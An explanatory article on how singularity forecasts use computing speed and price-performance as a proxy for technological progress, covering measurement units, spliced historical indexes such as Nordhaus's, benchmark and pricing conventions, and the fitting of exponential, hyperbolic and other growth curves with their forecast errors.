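# Computing operations per second as a measure of technological progress in singularity forecasts

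## What singularity forecasts claim and where computing power enters them

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep for present expectations to hold. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes an early use of the word from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers put dates on that point, many of them by tracking how many elementary calculations a computer performs per second, or how many it performs for a given price, and projecting when the figure would reach a significant level, such as an estimate for the human brain.

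These forecasts use computing power as a proxy for technological progress and machine intelligence because nobody can measure those directly, while anyone with a computer and a clock can count calculations per second.

### The units

Operations per second is the rate at which a machine carries out elementary calculations. Older sources count instructions, which are single steps of a program such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory, and give the rate in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Drawing on thirty years of work on computer vision, Hans Moravec (1998) reported in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that a 1 MIPS machine could track a white line on a mottled background, a 10 MIPS machine could follow complex patches of grey, and a 100 MIPS machine could follow a road.

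Newer sources count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The number of these operations performed per second is written FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for ten days, or 864,000 seconds, performs 8.64 × 10^20 FLOP. A machine a tenth as fast needs a hundred days to reach the same total. The training compute of an AI model is the total number of operations used to train it, so it doesn't show how fast they were performed.

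Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a fixed sum, commonly $1,000, buys. It can rise while the machines in use get no faster. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) reports that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from the 1960s to the end of the 1980s, because budgets shrank as fast as machines got cheaper. A machine cost about $10,000,000 in the mid-1960s and about $10,000 in the late 1980s, so price-performance rose a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1 MIPS per $1,000.

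The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If it stays constant at T years, the quantity grows exponentially, and after t years it equals its starting value times 2^(t/T). Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), a chart from Moravec's book *Robot*, covers 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. According to its heading, computing power rose a thousandfold every 20 years at first and every 10 years by the end. At those rates, the doubling time fell from about two years to about one.

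Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, though people often cite it as a law of computer speed. Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point was the number of components per circuit at which a component cost least, for circuits developed between 1959 and 1964. His article *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, printed in the magazine *Electronics* in 1965, estimated that this number was roughly doubling each year and projected 65,000 components by 1975. Halving that figure ten times gives about 64 components in 1965.

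Converting component counts into computing speed requires a further assumption. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) wrote that by the mid-1970s Moore put the doubling time for transistors at 24 months. Kurzweil assumed that the circuits also ran twice as fast, because electrons in a smaller circuit have less distance to travel, so computing power quadrupled over the same period. By this reckoning, computing power doubles every 12 months, and a forecaster who confuses it with the number of components will get the doubling time wrong by a factor of two.

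### What "singularity" means

Sandberg collected nine senses of the term from the literature and complained that writers mix them freely. Even the essay he credits with coining it, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, uses several. The last column of the table below shows which senses involve growth in some technological or cognitive capability. It follows Sandberg's own sorting except in the last row, infinite progress, which involves such growth by definition.

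| Sense | What happens | Growing quantity? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Yes |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next technology | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds above the human level come into being | No |
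| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee | No |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Yes |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment it stops speeding up | To some extent |
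| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Yes |

Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find the infinite version plausible. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he chose the word "singularity" by analogy with mathematics, where it means a place at which some regularity is lost and nothing need become infinite. He said that what lies beyond it is less knowable than what came before. This is the prediction horizon, a claim about what forecasters can know that can be true even if no measured series rises.

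Superintelligence does not require acceleration to emerge either. In Sandberg's simple model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt. Machines start far below humans and eventually surpass them. Observers who are poor at distinguishing between subhuman levels of intelligence see this steady growth as a sudden jump when machines pass the human level.

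Studies that fit curves to past growth assume that the singularity will emerge from a large process already under way. Sandberg concludes that such data can probably neither support nor dispute the intelligence-explosion and prediction-horizon senses of the term. An intelligence explosion starts when machines become good enough to design better machines, so a record that ends before then contains no example of that feedback loop. A century of computer speeds can therefore bear directly on accelerating change, but it can at most help to date the start of an intelligence explosion, assuming that the start depends on hardware.

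### Who adopted the measure

The original argument for an intelligence explosion did not depend on how fast computers were improving. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

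Good considered hardware but did not treat the brain's operations per second as a target. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he offered 1978 as his guess, "for what it is worth". He based the cost on the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cortex, but allowed that electronic parts about a million times faster than a neuron might reduce it. By 1965 he expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. He reasoned that a machine would probably need to do many things at once, as the brain does, but that one built from reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain uses.

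Moravec, a roboticist, treated computing power as the central issue. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. He compared switching operations in the brain and in circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the 1 MIPS then available to him. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) followed, with one section on measuring processing power and another on its growth.

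Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he objected that there was no guarantee the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. Critics of the measure have raised this objection ever since. McCarthy also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. If he was right on either count, hardware speed was the wrong measure of progress toward it.

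Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took the idea of a runaway from Good's argument and the timing from Moravec's hardware trend. Kurzweil, an inventor, plotted instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He preferred this measure to Moore's transistor count because it also reflects improvements in computer design, such as working on several instructions at once. He then presented the curve as one instance of a law of acceleration that covers all technology. Kurzweil therefore treated computing as an example of general acceleration as well as, like Vinge, the cause of the singularity.

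Operations per second caught on as a measure for understandable reasons. The record reaches back to mechanical calculators. The unit is physical, or nearly so, because a multiplication is the same on any machine, even if instructions differ between designs. The trend is also steep and fairly regular. Moravec found that calculating speed rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and that computation per unit of cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. The rival series seem weaker. Sandberg mentions an equation by Gerald Hawkins for the dates of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thought, which converges on the year 2053 and rests on five data points. Choosing which events count as mindsteps takes judgment, and recent events tend to look more important than old ones. Measuring a processor's speed requires less judgment of this kind.

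### From operations to a date

A forecast of this kind goes from machines to a calendar year in five links, though authors rarely set them all out.

1. Measured operations: someone collects the speeds and prices of past machines and converts them to one unit.
2. Extrapolated operations: a curve fitted to those points runs on into years for which there are no machines yet.
3. Machine capability: the forecaster chooses a level of computing, usually a brain-equivalent threshold (an estimate of the operations per second needed to match what a human brain does), and assumes that machines at that level will be able to do what people do, perhaps after a delay for software.
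4. Technology at large: capable machines speed up research in every field, or else computing is already a fair sample of how all technology grows.
5. A date: the year in which the curve crosses the threshold, plus any delay.

The measurements of computing power are the firmest part of a singularity forecast. Extrapolating from them requires some trust, since Moore's law is what *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on the original Dartmouth Conference on AI, calls a non-causal model: one can extend the trend without knowing what drives it. The essay describes how people extend the same reasoning to AI's capability. They see exponential growth in transistors, hard drives and network capacity, group AI with these technologies, and conclude that it must grow exponentially too. But belonging to that group is weak evidence about AI's growth rate, and Kurzweil himself called brain-level hardware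 "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

Vinge's 1993 forecast extrapolates from the improvement of computer hardware, which he says, citing Moravec, had followed a remarkably steady curve for decades. He reports that most participants in an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only once hardware was well past that level. After that, greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress of every kind, including the creation of still greater intelligence. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

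The predicted date for computers to match the brain depends heavily on how much computing the brain is assumed to do. One minority at the workshop thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. At a doubling time of 18 months, Moravec's figure for the 1980s, a thousandfold gap closes in ten doublings, or 15 years, and parity comes in 2007. A gap of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, and parity comes in 2042, 35 years later than under the first estimate.

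Vinge wrote that if the larger gap was real, there might never be a singularity, rather than just a later one, because hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s without machines able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. His version of the extrapolation therefore depends on a gain in machine capability that it is supposed to predict. He returned to the weak point in the 2005 talk, half-jokingly proposing a rule that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this rule, every thousandfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount to what software can do, so operations per second could rise steeply for decades while software improved little.

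## Choosing what to count and measuring it across two centuries of machines

Forecasters who measure computing have to decide which machines to count and whether to divide their speed by their price. They use four quantities, each suited to a different question.

| Quantity | Question it answers | What can raise it without better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the fastest machine | What is the largest calculation anyone can finish in a given time? | A bigger budget for one machine |
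| Price-performance | How much computing does a fixed sum buy? | Sellers cutting their margins |
| Total installed computing | How much calculation can a whole society do? | More machines |
| Training compute | How much calculation went into one AI model? | More chips or a longer run |

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) gives figures showing that the fastest computers can be far from the cheapest per unit of speed. The fastest supercomputer ran at 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 and at 280,600 billion in November 2006, a doubling about every 13 months. But IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Two years of falling prices explain a factor of about three, so the supercomputer was still roughly ten times as expensive.

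Installed computing power grew faster than the speed of individual machines. Nordhaus estimates that computer power per hour worked in the United States rose from about one unit in the mid-twentieth century to about 10^12 units in 2005, where one unit is the speed of a person calculating by hand. The median machine in his data became about seven million times as fast between the 1950s and 2000–2006. Most of the remaining increase must have come from the spread of computers into offices and homes.

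Training compute can also grow when chips don't improve. A developer who runs twice as many of the same chips for twice as long uses four times the compute.

The choice of quantity can move a forecast by decades. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier draft of Nordhaus's study, estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^15 FLOP/s. At the rates of improvement he observed, supercomputers would reach that level within six years, and a small machine of the same power would cost around $2,000 in 2025 and $1 in 2040. All three dates use the same estimate of the brain, but the first is for the fastest machine and the other two are for a machine at a given price.

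### From pencil and paper to benchmark suites

Nordhaus's published study covers 253 devices and measures their power relative to manual calculation. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has a computer power of one. The 2001 draft assumed a slower clerk, who needed 10 seconds to add and two minutes to multiply. That assumption alone makes every machine look about one and a half times as powerful relative to a person as it does in the published study.

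No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus used different tests for different periods. For machines up to about 1944, he used addition time, since nearly all commercial calculators did nothing but add. If a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. For recent machines, he used benchmark suites, which are sets of programs that testers time. One suite, SPEC CPU2000, includes programs for chess, file compression and weather modelling.

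To link two performance measures, an analyst needs a machine rated on both. The usual choice is the VAX 11-780, a Digital Equipment Corporation minicomputer that engineers rate by convention at 1 MIPS. Nordhaus estimates that it is about 150 million times as fast as manual calculation. A later computer that runs a benchmark a thousand times as fast as the VAX therefore scores about 150 billion on his scale. The textbook authors Hennessy and Patterson link five successive versions of the SPEC benchmark in the same way, using a scaling factor for each change of version.

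Errors in these links multiply. If five links each overstate the newer machines by 10%, the last segment of the series is 61% too high, or about eight months of progress at a doubling time of one year. A bad link creates a jump between segments without changing the slope within them, so the jump appears in the year the measure changes.

Nordhaus tested the whole spliced index directly. His colleague Ray Fair timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. Those times implied that the machine was 4.7 × 10^11 times as powerful as manual calculation, while the index gave 4.1 × 10^11. A 15% gap is reassuring for an index with so many links, though the test covers only arithmetic.

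### Two formulas for computer power

Both formulas use the length of a machine's word, meaning the number of binary digits (bits) it handles as one item. Moravec's formula treats computing power as the information a machine delivers per second:

Computer power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator is the information, in bits, that one instruction yields. It is the sum of a constant six bits, one bit for each doubling of memory, and half the word length. The denominator is the average time per instruction for a mix of seven additions to one multiplication.

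Knight's index, as Nordhaus prints it, is:

Computer power = 10^6 × [(word length − 7) × memory] ÷ [calculation time + input-output time]

Knight's index includes the time a machine spends moving data in and out, so a fast processor with a slow card reader gets a low score. He calibrated the index against how machines performed on real applications. According to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), his data cover 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967, and he used about 30 characteristics of each.

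Memory counts for far more in Knight's index than in Moravec's. The median memory in Nordhaus's data grew tenfold between the 1940s and the 1950s. With times and word length fixed, that growth raises Knight's index, as printed, tenfold, but raises Moravec's by only about 10 percent for a 32-bit machine.

Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which processed the 1890 US census, shows how Moravec's formula treats an unusual machine. The tabulator read about 0.53 punched cards per second and could only count them by category. In his draft, Nordhaus took the 288 punch positions on a card as the word length, and listed about 300 bytes of memory and a multiplication rate one hundredth of the addition rate. With these inputs, the formula's numerator is 6 + 8.2 + 144, or about 158 bits, and its denominator is 25.2 seconds, which gives 6.3 bits per second. The draft equates 20 million of these units with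 one MIPS, so the tabulator scores 3.1 × 10^-7 MIPS, which matches the draft's data table.

That score is nearly five times that of a 1905 Burroughs adding machine, and almost all of it comes from the width of the card. With a 20-bit word, enough for a six-digit number, the tabulator would score below the Burroughs. The same arithmetic shows an error in the draft. Its text gives the formula without halving the word length, but its data table fits the halved version.

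### A gain of trillions, nearly all since the war

In Nordhaus's main table, computing speed rose by a factor of 2.05 trillion between 1850 and 2006, computing per constant dollar by 7.1 trillion, and computing per hour of wages by 73 trillion. His abstract gives the range as 1.7 to 76 trillion, but that discrepancy is small compared with the 36-fold difference (about five doublings) between the growth in speed and in computing per hour of wages.

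Nearly all of the gain came after the 1940s. Before World War II, the best machines were between 10 and 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil. The table below gives Nordhaus's estimates of how quickly the real price of computing fell. His rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 69.3% means the price halves every year. Dividing 69.3 by the rate gives the halving time in years.

| Period | Logarithmic decline per year | Halving time |
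|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| From 1995 | 60.8% | 14 months |

Prices fell by about half each year, but a reader who takes 74.3% for an ordinary percentage will think they fell by three quarters.

Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though it cannot distinguish that year from those close to it. Addition speed alone shows the same jump, so his switch to a different performance measure at about 1944 is unlikely to explain it. His draft lists the Harvard Mark I of 1942 at 3.3 additions per second and the ENIAC, an electronic computer of 1946, at 5,000.

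Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same machine differed by as much as a factor of three. Errors of that size could distort the prewar part of the curve, but the median speed in his data rose more than ninetyfold from 1900–1939 to the 1940s and another seventyfold by the 1950s. He left open the timing and cause of the slower progress in the 1960s and 1970s.

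### A series made of records

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared technologies by the function they perform. They divided information technology into storage, transportation and transformation (calculation). Nagy, Farmer and colleagues later fitted curves to the data. Their 2011 paper, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, describes six measures, one of performance and one of cost for each function. The measures for calculation are MIPS and MIPS per dollar in 2004 prices, and they cover machines from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. According to the summary in Koh and Magee (2008), *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, capability in information technology had grown by 19% to 37% a year.

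A machine enters the series only if it beats every earlier machine in the dataset. Under this "best so far" rule, the compilers can miss any number of ordinary computers without affecting the series, as long as they include the record-setters. However, a single mistake can distort it. At a doubling time of 18 months, a rating ten times too high would keep real records out for five years, and the chart would show a sudden jump followed by a plateau. Nagy and colleagues excluded one machine, an Alpha Server from 2001, after Magee confirmed that its figures were wrong.

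Records also differ from ordinary practice. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan in four of five events. Nordhaus estimates that a champion's abacus had about 4.5 times the power of manual calculation. From Japanese licensing exams, he estimates that users at the lowest grade were only about 10% faster than someone working by hand. With manual calculation set at 1, the abacus would score about 4.5 in a series based on records but about 1.1 in one based on typical use.

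AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that Nordhaus's curve and Koh and Magee's both expand on data from Moravec. The two curves therefore support each other less than they seem to. The source list for Kurzweil's chart of calculations per second per $1,000, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, also includes Moravec's data. If Moravec misrated a machine, the mistake could appear in all three curves. John McCallum's collection of processor prices seems more independent. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in 2008, and Nordhaus drew on it for his later machines.

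### Different tasks, different speeds

DatacenterDynamics' *Performance myths and legends part I* lists seven ratings for the IBM 3081D, a 1981 mainframe, ranging from 1.4 to 40 MIPS. The high figures come from simple instructions that work on data already inside the processor, and the low ones from complex instructions. Someone who used a low rating for old machines and a high one for new machines could therefore overstate progress by nearly five doublings.

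MIPS ratings are still useful for comparing similar machines. *MIPS: The good, the bad and the useful* finds a high positive correlation between published ratings and tested performance when the machines are in one homogeneous environment. A singularity forecast doesn't meet that condition because it compares machines across a century.

Even the choice between instructions and floating-point operations changes the trend. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years. Over 30 years, the first rate would multiply performance per dollar by about 230,000 and the second by about 8,000.

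Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because they time whole programs, but the programs change. SPEC CPU2000, for example, includes a program from quantum chromodynamics, the physics of particles inside the atomic nucleus. No one in Knight's day would have used it to test a computer. Nordhaus argues that such changes bias the measured gain downward, because today's tasks were impossible a century ago and a price index that included them throughout would have fallen even faster than his. He may be right about the economic value of computers, but his argument matters little to a forecaster who wants only the number of operations.

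Two benchmarks can also give different rates of progress for the same machines. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese compared 30 personal computers from December 1998 to November 1999. Performance per constant dollar rose at 24% a year on one suite, WorldBench, and at 38% on another, SYSmark98, although the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. The standard errors were around 20 percentage points, so eleven months was too short a period to resolve the difference. Over 1992–2002, WorldBench gave 52% a year and Nordhaus's own index 62%. Over ten years, that difference amounts to a factor of 2.7.

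Manufacturers usually advertise peak speed, the rate at which a processor would run if it never had to wait for data, but programs do have to wait. *SPEC Balance* (2007) models the running time of scientific benchmarks as the sum of processor time, memory delay (latency) and data transfer time (bandwidth). For 31 benchmark programs, its predictions came within 6% of the published results. If a program spends half its time waiting for memory, doubling the processor's arithmetic speed shortens the run by only a quarter, and even an infinitely fast processor could at most halve it.

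Some tests measure memory bandwidth directly. The Stream benchmark measures how fast a machine can keep reading and writing large arrays, and The Shape of Code's *Memory bandwidth* (2024) describes 1,018 such measurements from 1991 to 2009. When peak FLOP/s grows faster than memory bandwidth, forecasts based on peak speed will overstate what programs gain.

### Short numbers on AI chips

AI chips add a further choice, because they can work with numbers of different lengths. A 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns, a 16-bit format 65,536, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second, but an operation on a shorter number still counts as one floating-point operation.

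Take an imaginary chip that costs $30,000 and performs 100 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, and suppose that its peak doubles each time the format halves. It then reaches 200 trillion at 16 bits, 400 trillion at 8 bits and 800 trillion at 4 bits. Three defensible conventions give three values for its price-performance:

- 32-bit peak: 3.3 trillion FLOP/s per $1,000
- 16-bit speed in use, at 40% of peak: 2.7 trillion FLOP/s per $1,000
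- 4-bit peak: 27 trillion FLOP/s per $1,000

The 4-bit figure is ten times the 16-bit one, which equals five years of progress at a doubling time of 18 months. A series that switches from 32-bit to 4-bit ratings will show a burst of growth when the format changes. A series that stays at 32 bits will understate growth, because it leaves out whatever developers gained by moving AI work to shorter formats. AI Impacts used a 32-bit series with data from about 2011 to 2017, and found that the lowest price of peak computing was on course to fall tenfold only every 10 to 16 years.

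The older formulas are little help here. Moravec's formula counts an operation on shorter numbers as less than a full operation. For a machine with a gigabyte of memory, shrinking the word from 32 bits to 4 lowers the numerator from 52 bits to 38, so an eightfold rise in speed counts as a 5.8-fold gain. Knight's formula subtracts seven from the word length and would give a 4-bit chip a negative score.

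### Prices, rents and a gap of seven orders of magnitude

Comparing price-performance across a century requires a deflator, an index that removes the general change in the value of money. Nordhaus used the price index for gross domestic product (GDP) in 2007 and consumer prices in the draft. He also deflated by wages, which rose faster than prices, and this raised his estimated gain from 7.1 trillion to 73 trillion. He considered wages in some ways the better choice, because a general price index already includes the falling price of computers.

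Failing to adjust for inflation understates progress in computing per dollar. Inflation of 3% a year multiplies prices by about 19 over a century, which hides more than four doublings. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) could not tell whether Kurzweil had adjusted his 2012 chart of calculations per second per $1,000 for inflation, and could not find his data sources.

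Government statisticians estimate a computer's quality from its components, a method called hedonic pricing. Their price index for personal computers fell by 28.6% a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing fell by 57.5% a year between 1990 and 2002. Part of the gap arises because a computer's price covers more than its processor. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and a Dell computer containing it cost $809. An analyst who counts only the processor's price gets 3.7 times the price-performance of one who counts the price of the whole machine.

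A computer's buyer pays once, while a renter pays by the second. Most users rented in Knight's day, and cloud computing has made renting common again, as The Shape of Code points out. To convert a purchase price into a cost of use, an analyst has to assume how long the machine lasts and how many hours it runs. *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later*, on the economics of data storage, spreads the price over three years. Nordhaus's draft charged 10% interest and 30% depreciation a year and assumed 2,000 hours of use. The published study cut depreciation to 10%, which halves the annual charge.

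This distinction probably explains why the vertical scale of the main chart in Nordhaus's draft differs from other sources, such as Moravec, by a factor of about ten million. AI Impacts noticed the discrepancy and suspected a labelling error. It repeated the warning in *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) and said that it had not had time to investigate.

The chart seems to show the cost of performing a million calculations, although its label suggests the price of a machine able to perform a million per second. The draft's entry for a Dell 8100 of 2001 illustrates the difference. The machine cost $1,620 and ran at 2,810 MIPS, or about $0.58 per MIPS. The draft's annual charge of 40% comes to $648, which over 2,000 hours of use is about $0.00009 per second, or $0.00000003 per million instructions. The draft lists $0.000000045, and operating costs presumably make up most of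 the difference. The purchase price per MIPS is about 13 million times the listed figure.

The published study supports this reading. It lists manual calculation at 278 hours of labour per million units of computer power. That is about one million seconds, the time a person would need to do a million computations at one per second.

The table compares the Dell with the IBM PC of 1982 under three conventions, using the prices, wages and speeds in the draft.

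| Convention | IBM PC, 1982 | Dell 8100, 2001 | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS per $1,000 of purchase price | 0.053 | 1,735 | 33,000 times | 15.2 months |
| Calculations per dollar of use | 830 million | 22 trillion | 27,000 times | 15.5 months |
| Calculations per hour of wages | 11 billion | 300 trillion | 27,000 times | 15.5 months |

The choice of convention barely affects the trend but greatly changes the level, and a forecast date depends on both. Someone who set a brain-equivalent threshold in dollars per MIPS of purchased hardware and looked for it on the draft's chart would get a date about 30 years too early. The two conventions differ by a factor of ten million, and prices take about that long to fall ten-million-fold at a doubling time of 15 months or so.

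## Fitting a curve to the series and stating its error

Forecasters predict computing performance by fitting a curve to the record of past machines. Curves that fit the same data equally well can give very different forecasts a few decades later. Forecasters have used five families of curve, which differ most clearly in their doubling time. At any moment, the doubling time equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. In the table, y is performance, t is the year, and the other letters are fitted constants.

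| Curve | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | log y = a + bt | Constant, at 0.693/b |
| Piecewise exponential | log y = a + bt up to a break year, then slope b + c | One constant before the break, another after it |
| Double exponential | log y = z + e^(h + kt) | Shrinks by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero |
| Hyperbolic | y = [1 + λ(a + bt)]^(1/λ), with λ below zero | Shrinks by the same number of days every year and reaches zero on a fixed date |
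| Logistic | y = A / [1 + e^(−(t − M)/W)] | Starts near 0.693W, is twice as long by the midpoint M, then lengthens without limit |

Only the hyperbola has a finite-time singularity. If its doubling time starts at 18 months and shrinks by 11 days a year, it reaches zero after 50 years, when the formula gives infinite performance. Performance on a double exponential stays finite, even though the doubling time keeps shrinking. A doubling time that starts at 18 months and halves every 50 years is nine months after 50 years and four and a half months after 100.

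Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date can have almost the same formula as growth that never does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates what happens when a quantity A grows at a rate that depends on its own size. A rate proportional to A gives exponential growth and a rate proportional to A log(A) gives double exponential growth, but with a rate proportional to A^1.001, A reaches infinity at a finite date. That last case corresponds to λ = −0.001 in the hyperbolic formula, and if the doubling time today were 18 months, A would reach infinity more than 2,000 years from now. Finding that λ is below zero therefore does little to narrow down the date.

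### Six series that reject the plain exponential

Koh and Magee fitted straight lines to the logarithms of their six series on storage, transmission and calculation. This method assumes that the trend is straight and that one machine's distance from the line doesn't help predict the next machine's. Nagy and colleagues examined the residuals and found that both assumptions failed.

They therefore fitted the hyperbolic formula, which becomes an exponential when λ is zero, and allowed the errors to be correlated. The correlation between two errors is e^(−gap/ρ), where the gap is the number of years between the observations and ρ is estimated for each series. If ρ were five years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.82 and errors ten years apart 0.14. One good design can keep several successive records above the trend, so an analyst who treats each record as independent evidence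 will be too sure of the slope.

The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. A separate test compared a single exponential with two exponential pieces joined at a break year estimated from the data. It also rejected the single exponential in all six series.

Nagy and colleagues scored each of the faster curves with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes every free parameter. The piecewise exponential beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four, but they judged the differences much too small to rank the curves. They also warned that the piecewise exponential would probably forecast badly despite its good scores, because a model that allows one change of trend gives no reason to rule out another. For the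 same reason, they declined to treat the fitted break years as technological revolutions.

The hyperbolic fits imply singularity dates, on which the formula divides by zero, but the uncertainties are "much too large to enable any meaningful timing of these singularities". Infinite performance is physically impossible, so even truly hyperbolic growth would have to follow some other curve before the singularity date.

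An appendix describes one mechanism that could produce a hyperbola. In it, an innovation arrives when the last of many requirements is met, and its unit cost is the negative logarithm of the probability that it has arrived by a given year. If the innovation must arrive by some latest year, the probability reaches one in that year, the cost falls to zero and performance per unit of cost becomes infinite. Without a latest year, the same assumptions give exponential growth or something slower. The derivation doesn't explain why a latest year should exist, so it doesn't support the forecast dates.

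The rejection of the plain exponential is convincing for the century as a whole, but it is weaker evidence of steady acceleration, because a single jump in the 1940s would also make the exponential fit badly. Nordhaus's halving times for the decades after 1945 lengthened from 18 months to 39 before dropping to 11, and none of the smooth curves describes this pattern. *What Next?*, an essay on research goals in information technology, describes much the same history piecewise, with performance per unit of price doubling every seven years between 1890 and 1960 and every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985.

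### How far the curves part

Three curves can describe an invented series whose doubling time was three years in 1950 and 18 months in 2000: a piecewise exponential with its break in 1980, a double exponential, and a hyperbola whose doubling time shrinks linearly. If all three are set to the same level in 2000, they give total growth from 1950 to 2000 of 11 million, 17 million and 9 million times, and they differ most in 1980, by a factor of about four. Estimates for a single early machine can differ by a factor of three, so real data might not be enough to tell the curves apart.

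The table shows what each curve predicts after 2000, as a multiple of performance in that year.

| Year | Piecewise exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10,000 | 42,000 | 130,000 |
| 2040 | 110 million | 54 billion | 14 quadrillion |
| 2050 | 11 billion | 300 trillion | Infinite |

After 20 years the highest forecast is 13 times the lowest. After 40 years it is more than 100 million times the lowest.

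Forecasts built on historical milestones face the same difficulty. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) revisited 28 milestones in the history of the universe that Kurzweil had used to argue for a singularity. An exponential and an alternative curve fitted the milestones about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the most recent one.

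### How error grows with the horizon

The curve that best fits past data may not forecast best, but a forecaster can test a method by hindcasting, which means using earlier data to forecast years whose outcomes are already known. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each trend to a few years of costs, forecast the years that followed and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years.

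They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves from its previous value by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effect of a bad year therefore persists and errors accumulate, whereas an ordinary regression treats a bad year as a temporary departure from a fixed line. With independent shocks, the variance of the forecast error grows as τ + τ²/m, where τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the drift.

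The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond matched them by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few series were long enough to test this.

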